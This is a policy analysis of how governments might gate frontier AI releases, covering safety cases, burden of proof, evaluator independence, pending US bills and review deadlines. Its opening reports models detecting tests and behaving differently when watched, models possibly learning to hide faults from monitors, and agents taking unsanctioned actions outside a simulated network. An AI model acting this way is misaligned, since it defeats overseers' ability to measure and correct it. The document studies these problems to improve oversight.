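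A model may also recognise that it is in a test. It could then behave better than it would in real use, or take more risks because it has concluded that the situation is not real. AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra result. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it currently detects reasoning about grading and monitoring only when the model writes it down, so the true rate may be higher than the detected rate.

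An authority shouldn't treat a drop in observed misbehaviour as an improvement unless it has separate evidence that the monitoring still works. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to hide them.

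Incident records help because they come from real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. But records also need to include context that a count of incidents would leave out. During AISI tests that led to unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network, the agents had live internet access and no explicit instructions on how they could use it, according to OpenAI.

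### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case connects these separate results to the decision. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supplies evidence for each. Suppose that Larkfield has repaired Heron's classifier and wants to launch the public chatbot under the $50 million limit used earlier. A short claim tree might look like this:

- **Main claim:** as a hosted chatbot, Heron adds less than $50 million a year in expected cyber damage.
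  - **Claim 1:** without safeguards it would add at most $200 million. *Evidence: attack-range results and crime statistics.*
  - **Claim 2:** fewer than a quarter of determined criminals get past the safeguards.
    - **Claim 2a:** the classifier lets through at most 2% of attack requests. *Evidence: 150 varied attacks, all blocked.*
    - **Claim 2b:** no criminal gets more than ten tries. *Evidence: a test of account closures.*
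  - **Claim 3:** nobody can use Heron without its safeguards. *Evidence: a security audit of the servers that hold the weights.*
  - **Claim 4:** Larkfield will notice if any of this stops being true. *Evidence: monitoring records and drills.*

If the classifier blocks every attempt in 150 trials, testers can be 95% confident that it lets through no more than 2% of attempts. At a 2% rate, about 18.3% of criminals would succeed within ten tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and 18.3% of $200 million is about $37 million.

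The tree also shows a reviewer which claims to challenge. If a banned user can open a second account, each criminal gets 20 tries, about 33% of them succeed, and the damage rises to $66 million. The main claim then fails because claim 2b was wrong, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The figure in claim 2a also holds only for attacks like the 150 in the test, so it would have to be reassessed for a new kind of attack.

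OpenAI now supports this approach for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that developers can't fully predict.

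Those guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, but this wording does not require a review.

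If the largest developers can't yet write a complete safety case, a law that demanded one would either block every release or lead officials to accept weak ones. A better rule would require a complete tree of claims but allow gaps in the evidence, provided the developer marks each gap and explains what safeguard will cover it in the meantime. For Heron, Larkfield might have no good evidence for claim 2b and agree to check users' identities until it does.

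### Who has to prove what?

Evidence is often inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows Heron's classifier to let through at most 5% of attacks, and 2 out of 100 get through in testing. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. Heron would be kept off the market if Larkfield had to show that the rate is below 5%, but would go on sale if the authority had to show that it is above 5%.

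The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it gives the developer a reason to run more tests. Larkfield has the model, the logs and the money to do so. If it had to prove its case, it could run 500 trials, and 10 failures would then give an interval of about 1% to 4%, comfortably below the limit. If doubt counted in its favour, it would do better to stop at 100 trials.

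OpenAI already accepts much of this burden under its own rules. Its framework forbids deploying a model with High capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". In August, it followed the same principle by keeping its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

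The argument against requiring proof of safety is that nobody can prove a model safe in every respect. Officials who dislike a company could always ask for one more test, and hospitals and software firms would meanwhile go without a tool that might protect them. A government that has to show that a model is dangerous, as the Secretary of Commerce would under the FRONTIER Act, must at least name a specific danger.

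A statute can answer both concerns by dividing the burden of proof. The authority would first have to show, with a published test, that the model had reached a capability threshold. If the result was inconclusive, the model would count as having reached it, since the developer can usually pay for more test runs. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards met a published pass mark. If they did, the authority could refuse approval only with specific evidence of a danger that was not anticipated when the pass mark was set.

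### What a published evidence standard would state

Even if the test questions stay secret, a developer should be able to read the following for each capability class before it applies:

1. **The claim under test.** The standard should state whether a threshold refers to a score on a named version of a test or to a wider ability, and how much statistical confidence a finding needs.
2. **The minimum effort.** It should set the time, tokens, tools and number of attempts, and require testers to continue if the score is still rising at the limit. A refusal should not count as inability.
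3. **The access.** Evaluators should receive the final model with and without safeguards, its reasoning where available, the developer's best tools, and the relevant incident logs.
4. **The scoring rules.** Testers should fix these in advance, including how they treat rule-breaking. If another reasonable rule would put the model on the other side of the threshold, they should report both results.
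5. **The safeguard pass mark.** It should combine a maximum failure rate with a minimum time for experts to find a universal jailbreak, and require some attacks that the developer has not seen.
6. **The complete record.** Developers should submit every relevant test, with the number of runs and any known faults. OpenAI had to correct some of Astra's health scores in September because of a misconfigured evaluation, and AISI's range had its router error, so the standard also needs a procedure for corrections.
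7. **The burden at each step.** The standard should state who must prove what, and what follows if the evidence remains inconclusive when the review period ends.
8. **The life of the evidence.** Each result should have a date after which the authority no longer relies on it without a new check. For hacking, where a range that AISI expected to last through 2026 fell before the year ended, that period should be months.

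## Who should test, and who should decide?

An approval procedure involves three jobs. An evaluator measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. A deciding authority applies the law to those results and admits, restricts or refuses the model. An overseer checks the work of both and can correct it. If one body did all three jobs, an official who wanted a particular decision could design the tests to support it, and nobody else would be able to notice.

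### Who does each job now

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, and promised it access to major new models before and after release. By June 2026 it was also working with Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI can tell a company what it has found and suggest fixes, but neither it nor UK AISI can delay a launch. Private evaluators such as METR also depend on developers' goodwill, because a developer that dislikes their findings can stop giving them access.

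Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a part in designing the classified test for hacking ability and lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered, so the same agency is largely responsible for both testing and the first decision.

In the Fable 5 case, the decision was too loosely connected to the evaluation. Anthropic says that testers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, rated the model's safeguards highly. Nothing required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to consult them before he restricted the model, or to explain why he disagreed. He may have had intelligence that the testers lacked. A statute could allow for that by letting the decider depart from the evaluator's findings, but only with written reasons.

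Oversight is the least developed of the three jobs. Members of Congress have written letters and questioned officials, but they can't easily check whether officials are following a framework that the White House won't publish.

### When the developer judges itself

For most launches, the developer makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve only in certain cases.

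The people at Anthropic who decide whether to release a model have had more discretion since February 2026, when version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Previously, an employee or director who wanted to stop a launch could point to that promise. Now they have to persuade others that the risk is too high, possibly including colleagues who have spent a year building the model.

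Developers sometimes decide not to release their own models. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is good evidence that self-restraint can work, since the company gave up revenue and no law required it to wait. But OpenAI could have reversed the decision at any time, and outsiders cannot tell how many released models an independent authority would have held back.

The financial pressure to release models is growing. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade. About 80% of that is non-cancellable, so the company would owe roughly $414 billion whether or not a given model goes on sale. The piece argues that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until Congress sets up a licensing system. Investors could reasonably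 reply that a prospectus exists to disclose such risks, but disclosure doesn't make the company a more neutral judge of its own models.

### The White House Accord

The Accord on Super Intelligence, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, is meant to strengthen checks inside the companies. On 3 December 2026 the signatories agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA (2026) reports that each company is also to announce by the end of December how it will introduce internal controls, for instance to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January.

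The board committee could be a more useful check than the auditor, because directors can overrule a chief executive and an auditor can't. But directors also have a duty to the company, and the committee will review compliance with the Accord, not individual launches. The companies have committed to having an auditor and a committee by set dates, without settling what either may see, publish or stop. Since the Accord is voluntary, no official could enforce it against a company that ignored its auditor.

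### Should the evaluator's findings bind anyone?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal law in June 2026. They agree that outsiders should examine the most capable models, but disagree about what should happen when the results are bad.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI a permanent institution and eventually require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy, then publish the findings and its response. Certified private assessors would also periodically examine internal models, security, and progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI wants companies to remain liable for severe harm, but it gives no figures for penalties and no numerical threshold for coverage. It would also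 bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems.

Publicity would put some pressure on a developer. If Larkfield launched the invented model Heron after CAISI had warned about its classifier, hospitals, insurers and anyone who later sued would know about the warning. The pressure would be weaker if Larkfield could redact the most damaging passages. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of OpenAI's proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the developer would write its own transparency report and decide what to withhold. She suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions.

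In an essay covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". The detailed framework that Anthropic published with the essay is more cautious. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their risk reports.

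An agency could act if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer in proportion to the developer's worldwide revenue, ban it from deploying further covered models until it fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The agency could block releases this way, but a developer in good standing could still launch without anyone's approval.

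Anthropic also offers lawmakers a list of safeguards against overreach, one of which would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect a developer from a hostile official, but it would give the evaluator most of the real power. If the evaluator wrongly found no significant risk, the agency would have no grounds to act, even if its own experts were worried.

The company has since narrowed its proposal. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a draft, obtained by Politico, under which the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Automated AI research, which Anthropic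 listed in June, is no longer a ground for action. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could halt a model on its own. Such a law would seem to rule out another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

### A standards body run by the industry

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, member-funded non-profit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them, and can fine or expel them. Hassabis was also among the AI leaders who backed calls for slower development in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

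A body built on this model could pay industry salaries and change technical rules without waiting for Congress, but the largest companies would be paying the people who judge them. FINRA's safeguards against this conflict depend on government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI body without those powers behind it would be another voluntary accord, because a company that disliked a decision could leave.

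Giving a private body the power to refuse a release might also be unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Congress could reduce this risk by having the industry body test models and make recommendations, while a public official makes the binding decision.

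### The bills in Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. It would have applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them. These companies would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and publish their risk assessments before a release, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

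The two representatives then split the draft into several bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report by launch day and report critical safety incidents.
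- **Large developers** have also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit compliance with it every year.
- **Very large developers** have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports at least every six months on whether their safeguards are good enough.

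Anyone in the top two tiers must file a disclosure statement each year to develop or operate a frontier model. The bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete statement, so the requirement does not work like a licence. The fine for not filing is only $10,000 a day.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's work on a model, including the model's use inside the company, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer that defied such an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $10 million is about 18% of a day's revenue, while the $1 million a day for most other breaches is less than 2%.

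The emergency power might not cover a model like Heron. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In the earlier example, Heron's weak classifier added about $147 million a year in expected damage, spread over many hospital break-ins that cost $20 million each. The verifier could recommend a better classifier, but the Secretary could not suspend Heron based on those figures.

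The verifier has a harder job than an ordinary auditor because it must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could mean weighing faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. That is a political judgement, and a private firm has no special claim to make it. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to specify how much risk is too much.

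Some other proposals would go further. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing by the Department of Energy a condition of deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still an outline, would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the outline would also require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get permission from Congress to operate, but doesn't define "AI company".

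| Proposal | Coverage | Main evaluator | What officials could do | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The "most capable" models | CAISI | Test and recommend changes | No figures |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus a revenue or spending test | Independent evaluator | Block or restrict after a listed violation, perhaps only through a court | Fines that rise with global revenue |
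| Great American AI Act (draft) | Over $500 million in revenue and a frontier model | Licensed auditor | License auditors and seek fines | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Licensed verifier, for the top tier | Suspend or restrict on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Make testing a condition of release | Daily fines |

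The FRONTIER Act may change before it gets a vote. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and would override only weaker state laws. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Under his bill, employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. These proposals have more support in the incoming Congress than they had in the summer, but President Trump could still veto either bill.

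### Who pays the evaluator?

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator will tend to prefer a lenient one. Suppose the law allows Heron's classifier to miss at most 5% of attacks, and five licensed evaluators, each using its own methods, would estimate the rate at 3%, 4%, 6%, 7% and 9%. Heron will pass if its developer, Larkfield, can guess which evaluators are lenient and hire one of them, but it has only a two-in-five chance if the agency picks the evaluator at random.

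Most of the proposals deal with the cruder forms of this conflict. The FRONTIER Act bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars payment that depends on the result. It leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again next year. Anthropic's June framework has better remedies, including a common industry fund to pay evaluators, cooling-off periods before their staff can take jobs with developers, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases.

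Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competition makes verifiers better. Under the FRONTIER Act, rival organisations could improve their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up. That is a good argument against writing one test into law. But revocation is a slow guard against leniency, because catastrophes are rare and a careless verifier might keep its licence for years before anything went wrong. The bill would also let officials order an extra assessment to try to reproduce a verifier's findings, which is more useful. If officials chose reports at random, verifiers would have to assume that any report might be checked.

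Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, because one claim could bankrupt them. But immunity removes a reason to be careful, so the licensing rules would have to provide another.

A government evaluator avoids the client problem but may have conflicts of its own. The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American exports, and under the FRONTIER Act its Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could overrule that official. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened an inquiry in November into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions about an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. An inquiry isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but the deciding official should have to meet disclosure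 rules at least as strict as the evaluator's.

The bill gives some oversight to people outside the department. Congress would receive every emergency order, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers were really independent of the industry. One weakness is that the bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one. A Secretary who publishes none could therefore issue a final order without an assessment.

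### Staff and secrets

OpenAI's proposal depends heavily on CAISI's capacity, and Khan notes that many of the methods it would need don't exist yet. According to ArcaMax, the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, plus licence fees. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so even if CAISI spent the whole $100 million on testing them, it would have about $20 million a year for each. She suggests that with so few companies to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private profession that someone would first have to create.

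Funding is only part of the problem, because the people who can test frontier models can usually earn far more by building them. OpenAI proposes special hiring rules and temporary postings for AI researchers. This would bring in current knowledge, but some researchers would be testing the products of a past or future employer. At a minimum, they should not test that company's models for a fixed period.

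Evaluators need access to a developer's secrets, and each evaluator that receives them is another target for thieves. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The FRONTIER Act leaves more control with the company, which may make auditors work on its premises and restrict note-taking. Any such limits on verifiers must be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. That seems a fair compromise, because testers can measure what a model does on the developer's servers without taking a copy.

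Government evaluators have an advantage with the most sensitive questions because they can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of nuclear weapons or with intelligence about foreign hackers. Khan warns, however, that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form. Officials may also have to keep the reasons for a refusal secret, whereas under Anthropic's framework a private evaluator could publish its disagreement with a developer. It would therefore make sense for government to run the classified weapons and cyber tests and for private evaluators to publish their work on safeguards and company practices.

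### Capture and the advantage to large companies

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, even without bribery. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of AI self-improvement with help from frontier developers, who understand the subject best. Khan worries that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Excluding the developers would probably produce bad tests, so she proposes letting everyone else see and answer their advice. Changes to binding rules should go through public notice and comment, and the agency should give its reasons. The FRONTIER Act requires this for all its regulations.

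Large companies may also gain from rules that they can afford and newcomers can't. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using Amodei's proposal to lock in its own dominance. Khan compares mandatory audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the frontier. The usual reply is that the thresholds spare small firms, which is largely true of these proposals.

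But the exemptions can exempt large companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI development in three years but earned only $3 billion would not need a verifier, even if its model were the most dangerous in the country. The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets that official raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them.

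## What may the gate decide, by when, and what must it publish?

A statute that creates an admission gate should list the decisions the authority may make, so that officials cannot invent others. De Mooy proposes five decisions, each with a written rationale tied to published standards. The last column of the table suggests what each rationale would need to contain.

| Outcome | When it fits | What the written reasons should state |
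|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The model is below every threshold, or its safeguards pass | The version tested, the tests and the thresholds |
| Proceed with conditions | A known weakness has a known remedy | Each condition, the finding behind it and what would end it |
| Limited deployment | The safeguards are good enough for some users only | Which users or uses, and why the evidence does not support a wider release |
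| Bounded delay | One identifiable question is still open | The missing evidence, who must supply it and the date the delay ends |
| Restriction under a named power | No milder outcome would deal with the danger | The legal power, the finding that satisfies it and why milder outcomes would fail |

The list does not include outright refusal because De Mooy wrote it for a voluntary framework, in which officials can hold a model back only under another law. Under a statutory gate, the statute would be the named power, and a refusal would fall under the fifth outcome.

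A closed list also rules out informal decisions. For instance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's phone call to OpenAI's chief executive before the GPT-5.6 launch was not one of the five outcomes, and it left the company with no written reasons to answer.

The authority should decide separately on each form of release. For Heron, the hypothetical model with strong hacking skills, it chose limited deployment for vetted security firms and, in effect, a bounded delay for the public chatbot. If the authority had been limited to a single verdict on the whole model, it would have had to either keep Heron from defenders or let the public use it with a weak classifier.

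### How long should a review last?

The draft order that President Trump declined to sign in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the reduction a minor win for the technology industry, because the rest of the order stayed much the same.

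The time evaluators need depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the hardest British cyber range took 42.6 hours, so twelve runs would take about three weeks one after another, or a few days side by side if the evaluator had enough hardware. Fourteen days could therefore be enough for hacking tests if the set-up is ready, but would leave little time for the developer to fix a fault and the evaluator to retest. Thirty days would allow for that. Even 90 days would barely be enough for a laboratory trial with human volunteers, since the experiments alone took eight weeks in the largest one so far.

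Longer reviews also use up more of a developer's lead. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. A 90-day review would use up about three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day review about a quarter. The loss can be smaller if officials begin testing while the developer is still finishing its own checks.

Executive Order 14409 sets no time limit on the stage after the review, when only trusted partners have the model. A statute should cap the whole period before public release. Otherwise officials could finish the review on time and then keep the model in the partner stage for months.

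### Starting and stopping the clock

De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 case left undefined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, and what happens when it expires.

The natural day to start the review period is the day the authority has a complete file and working access to the final model. But officials then control the timing, because they decide what "complete" means. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer responsible for thalidomide, repeatedly told the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, and each time the 60-day review period under the 1938 law began again. She kept the drug off the American market until doctors abroad had linked it to severe birth defects. Her persistence protected many children, but a hostile official could use the same method to hold back any product indefinitely.

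A law could give the authority five working days to list what is missing from the file, and treat the file as complete if the authority lists nothing. Later requests for information would not restart the count.

The review clock should stop only for things the developer controls. It would stop, for example, if Larkfield, Heron's developer, withdrew the evaluator's access, left a specific question unanswered, or changed the model so much that earlier results no longer applied. If the clock kept running in such cases, a developer could use up the review period by giving testers a faulty connection. The clock would not stop because the authority was short of staff or computers, or because another agency wanted to look at the model.

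Officials should extend a review only to answer a question that more testing can answer. For example, Heron's score might still be rising when the testers reach their limit, or they might find a serious jailbreak on day 28. One extension of 15 days, with written reasons from a senior official, would cover most such cases. De Mooy's "bounded delay" has much the same effect, so the law should count both against one limit. Otherwise officials could use up an extension and then order a delay.

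### What happens if nobody decides?

American drug law uses both possible defaults for when the regulator has not made a decision. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files its plan with the FDA and may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a hold. To sell the drug, it must wait for approval, even if the decision is late. Congress chose this stricter rule in 1962.

| Procedure | Time allowed | If officials have not decided by then |
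|---|---|---|
| Start of a US drug trial | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Sale of a new US drug, 1938 to 1962 | 60 days | The company could sell it |
| Sale of a new US drug since 1962 | 180 days | The drug stays off the market |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Not stated |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A period set by statute | The developer may deploy |
| De Mooy's proposal | A fixed maximum | The developer may release, unless the government invokes a legal power |

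The two drug rules differ because trials and sales carry different risks. A trial exposes a limited number of volunteers, who are monitored by doctors, and the FDA can halt it. A sale exposes everyone who takes the drug. Limited access to a hosted model resembles a trial because the developer knows who the users are, keeps logs and can switch the model off. Publishing a model's weights resembles a sale, except that nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

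The comparison fails in other ways. Patients at a hospital that criminals attack with Heron have not agreed to the risk, as volunteers in a drug trial have. A drug's formula stays fixed after approval, but developers keep changing their models. Drug companies can test a medicine on the kind of people who will take it, but no evaluator can run a controlled trial on real criminals.

Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* rejects the comparison with drugs altogether. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in May 2026, after the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of requiring AI systems to be "proven safe" as drugs are. Castro regards models as information products, closer to software, publishing or speech than to a substance that enters the body. American law mostly punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of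 requiring permission first. His argument is reasonable for a chatbot's opinions but weaker for a model that can break into a network by itself, because that harm comes from what the program does and not from what anyone reads.

#### Choosing which mistake to risk

Whichever default a law sets, it will sometimes be wrong. Releasing by default lets some dangerous models out, and refusing by default holds some safe ones back. Release by default costs less when:

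chance of serious harm × size of the harm < cost of delay

Suppose Heron's review period ends without a determination and the evaluator needs one more month. Waiting would cost $8 million in lost sales and defensive work. There is a one-in-five chance that Heron is as dangerous as its first tests suggested.

If Heron is dangerous, releasing it as a hosted chatbot with a weak classifier would add about $147 million a year in expected damage, or $12 million a month. The authority could suspend it once the tests were finished, so only one month of damage counts. The expected cost of release is 0.2 × $12 million = $2.4 million, which is less than $8 million, so the authority should allow Larkfield to launch.

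The answer changes if Larkfield wants to publish the weights. Users could then remove the classifier, which would raise the damage to $200 million a year, and the authority could not stop the damage after a month. If criminals used Heron for three years before something better replaced it, the total would be $600 million. The expected cost of release would be 0.2 × $600 million = $120 million, fifteen times the cost of waiting. Refusal by default would still be cheaper even if a month's delay cost $80 million.

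With these figures, release by default is right for the hosted chatbot if the chance that Heron is dangerous is no more than about two in three. For open weights, it is right only if that chance is no more than about one in 75.

The calculation assumes that another month of testing would reveal the danger. If the evaluator had an even chance of finding it, waiting would prevent only half the expected loss. A monthly average is also a poor guide to the risk from biological weapons, because an attacker could save instructions from a model during one month of hosted access and use them years later.

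OpenAI's default of automatic permission protects developers from a government that blocks releases by underfunding its own evaluator. In her markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, because the liability and disclosure that remain after a release can't undo a catastrophe.

A statute could combine these positions. After one extension, a hosted model could launch with its safeguards on while the review continued, and the authority could still suspend it. Developers could not release open weights, or any model that had already tested above the upper threshold for biological weapons, until the authority made a decision. Developers of those models would need some protection against indefinite delay, such as a right to ask a court to order a decision by a set date.

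### Does approval slow innovation without improving safety?

Castro also objects more broadly to requiring permission, partly because developers often build new models within months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. He expects the requirement to add delay, uncertainty and legal costs, which would discourage experiments. He also expects companies to compete on their standing with regulators instead of on the quality of their models. He adds that foreign developers would carry on, and anyone could download their open models.

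Castro thinks the deeper problem is weak computer security. Attackers already exploit insecure code and old systems without advanced AI, and in his view AI has only "changed the economics" of these attacks. He would give CAISI more money, keep its testing collaborative and focus on securing vulnerable systems.

The aircraft figure is a poor guide to the current proposals because most of them measure the review in days. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns about $1.6 billion in 30 days, but it keeps most of that during a review because its older models stay on sale. A fixed delay is also easier to plan for than an order that arrives on a Friday evening. But Castro is right that agencies miss deadlines, so a short review period protects innovation only if the law also specifies what happens when the period ends without a decision.

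The *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent on 11 May, proposes applying the requirement only to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. These thresholds address the worry about start-ups, but they would miss a dangerous model from a smaller company.

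The objection about political pressure is harder to answer. Castro argued that Anthropic's contract dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have delayed all the company's frontier models. A month after his article, the government restricted Anthropic's two newest models without any approval law, so the leverage he feared already exists. A gate could reduce that leverage by requiring officials to decide by a deadline and give reasons, or increase it by giving them a chance to intervene at every launch.

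Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that reviewers step aside if their agency is in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action with the developer. This rule would now bar NSA staff from reviewing Anthropic's models, because the NSA belongs to the Department of War and Anthropic is challenging that department's "supply chain risk" designation in court. The rule would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it would also exclude some of the government's best judges of hacking ability. CAISI or a national laboratory would have to be ready to replace them.

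Castro's claim that approval would not improve safety is too strong, though supporters concede part of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls pre-release gates "necessary but insufficient". It cites reports that unauthorised users accessed Claude Mythos, which was not on general release, and also asks for incident reporting. An approval requirement complements better security, because defenders can use the delay before release to repair their systems.

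Castro does not estimate how much a short review would reduce innovation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation does not estimate how much harm it would prevent. The objection is most convincing against long reviews of many models and least convincing against a 30-day review of the few most capable models each year.

### What can be public?

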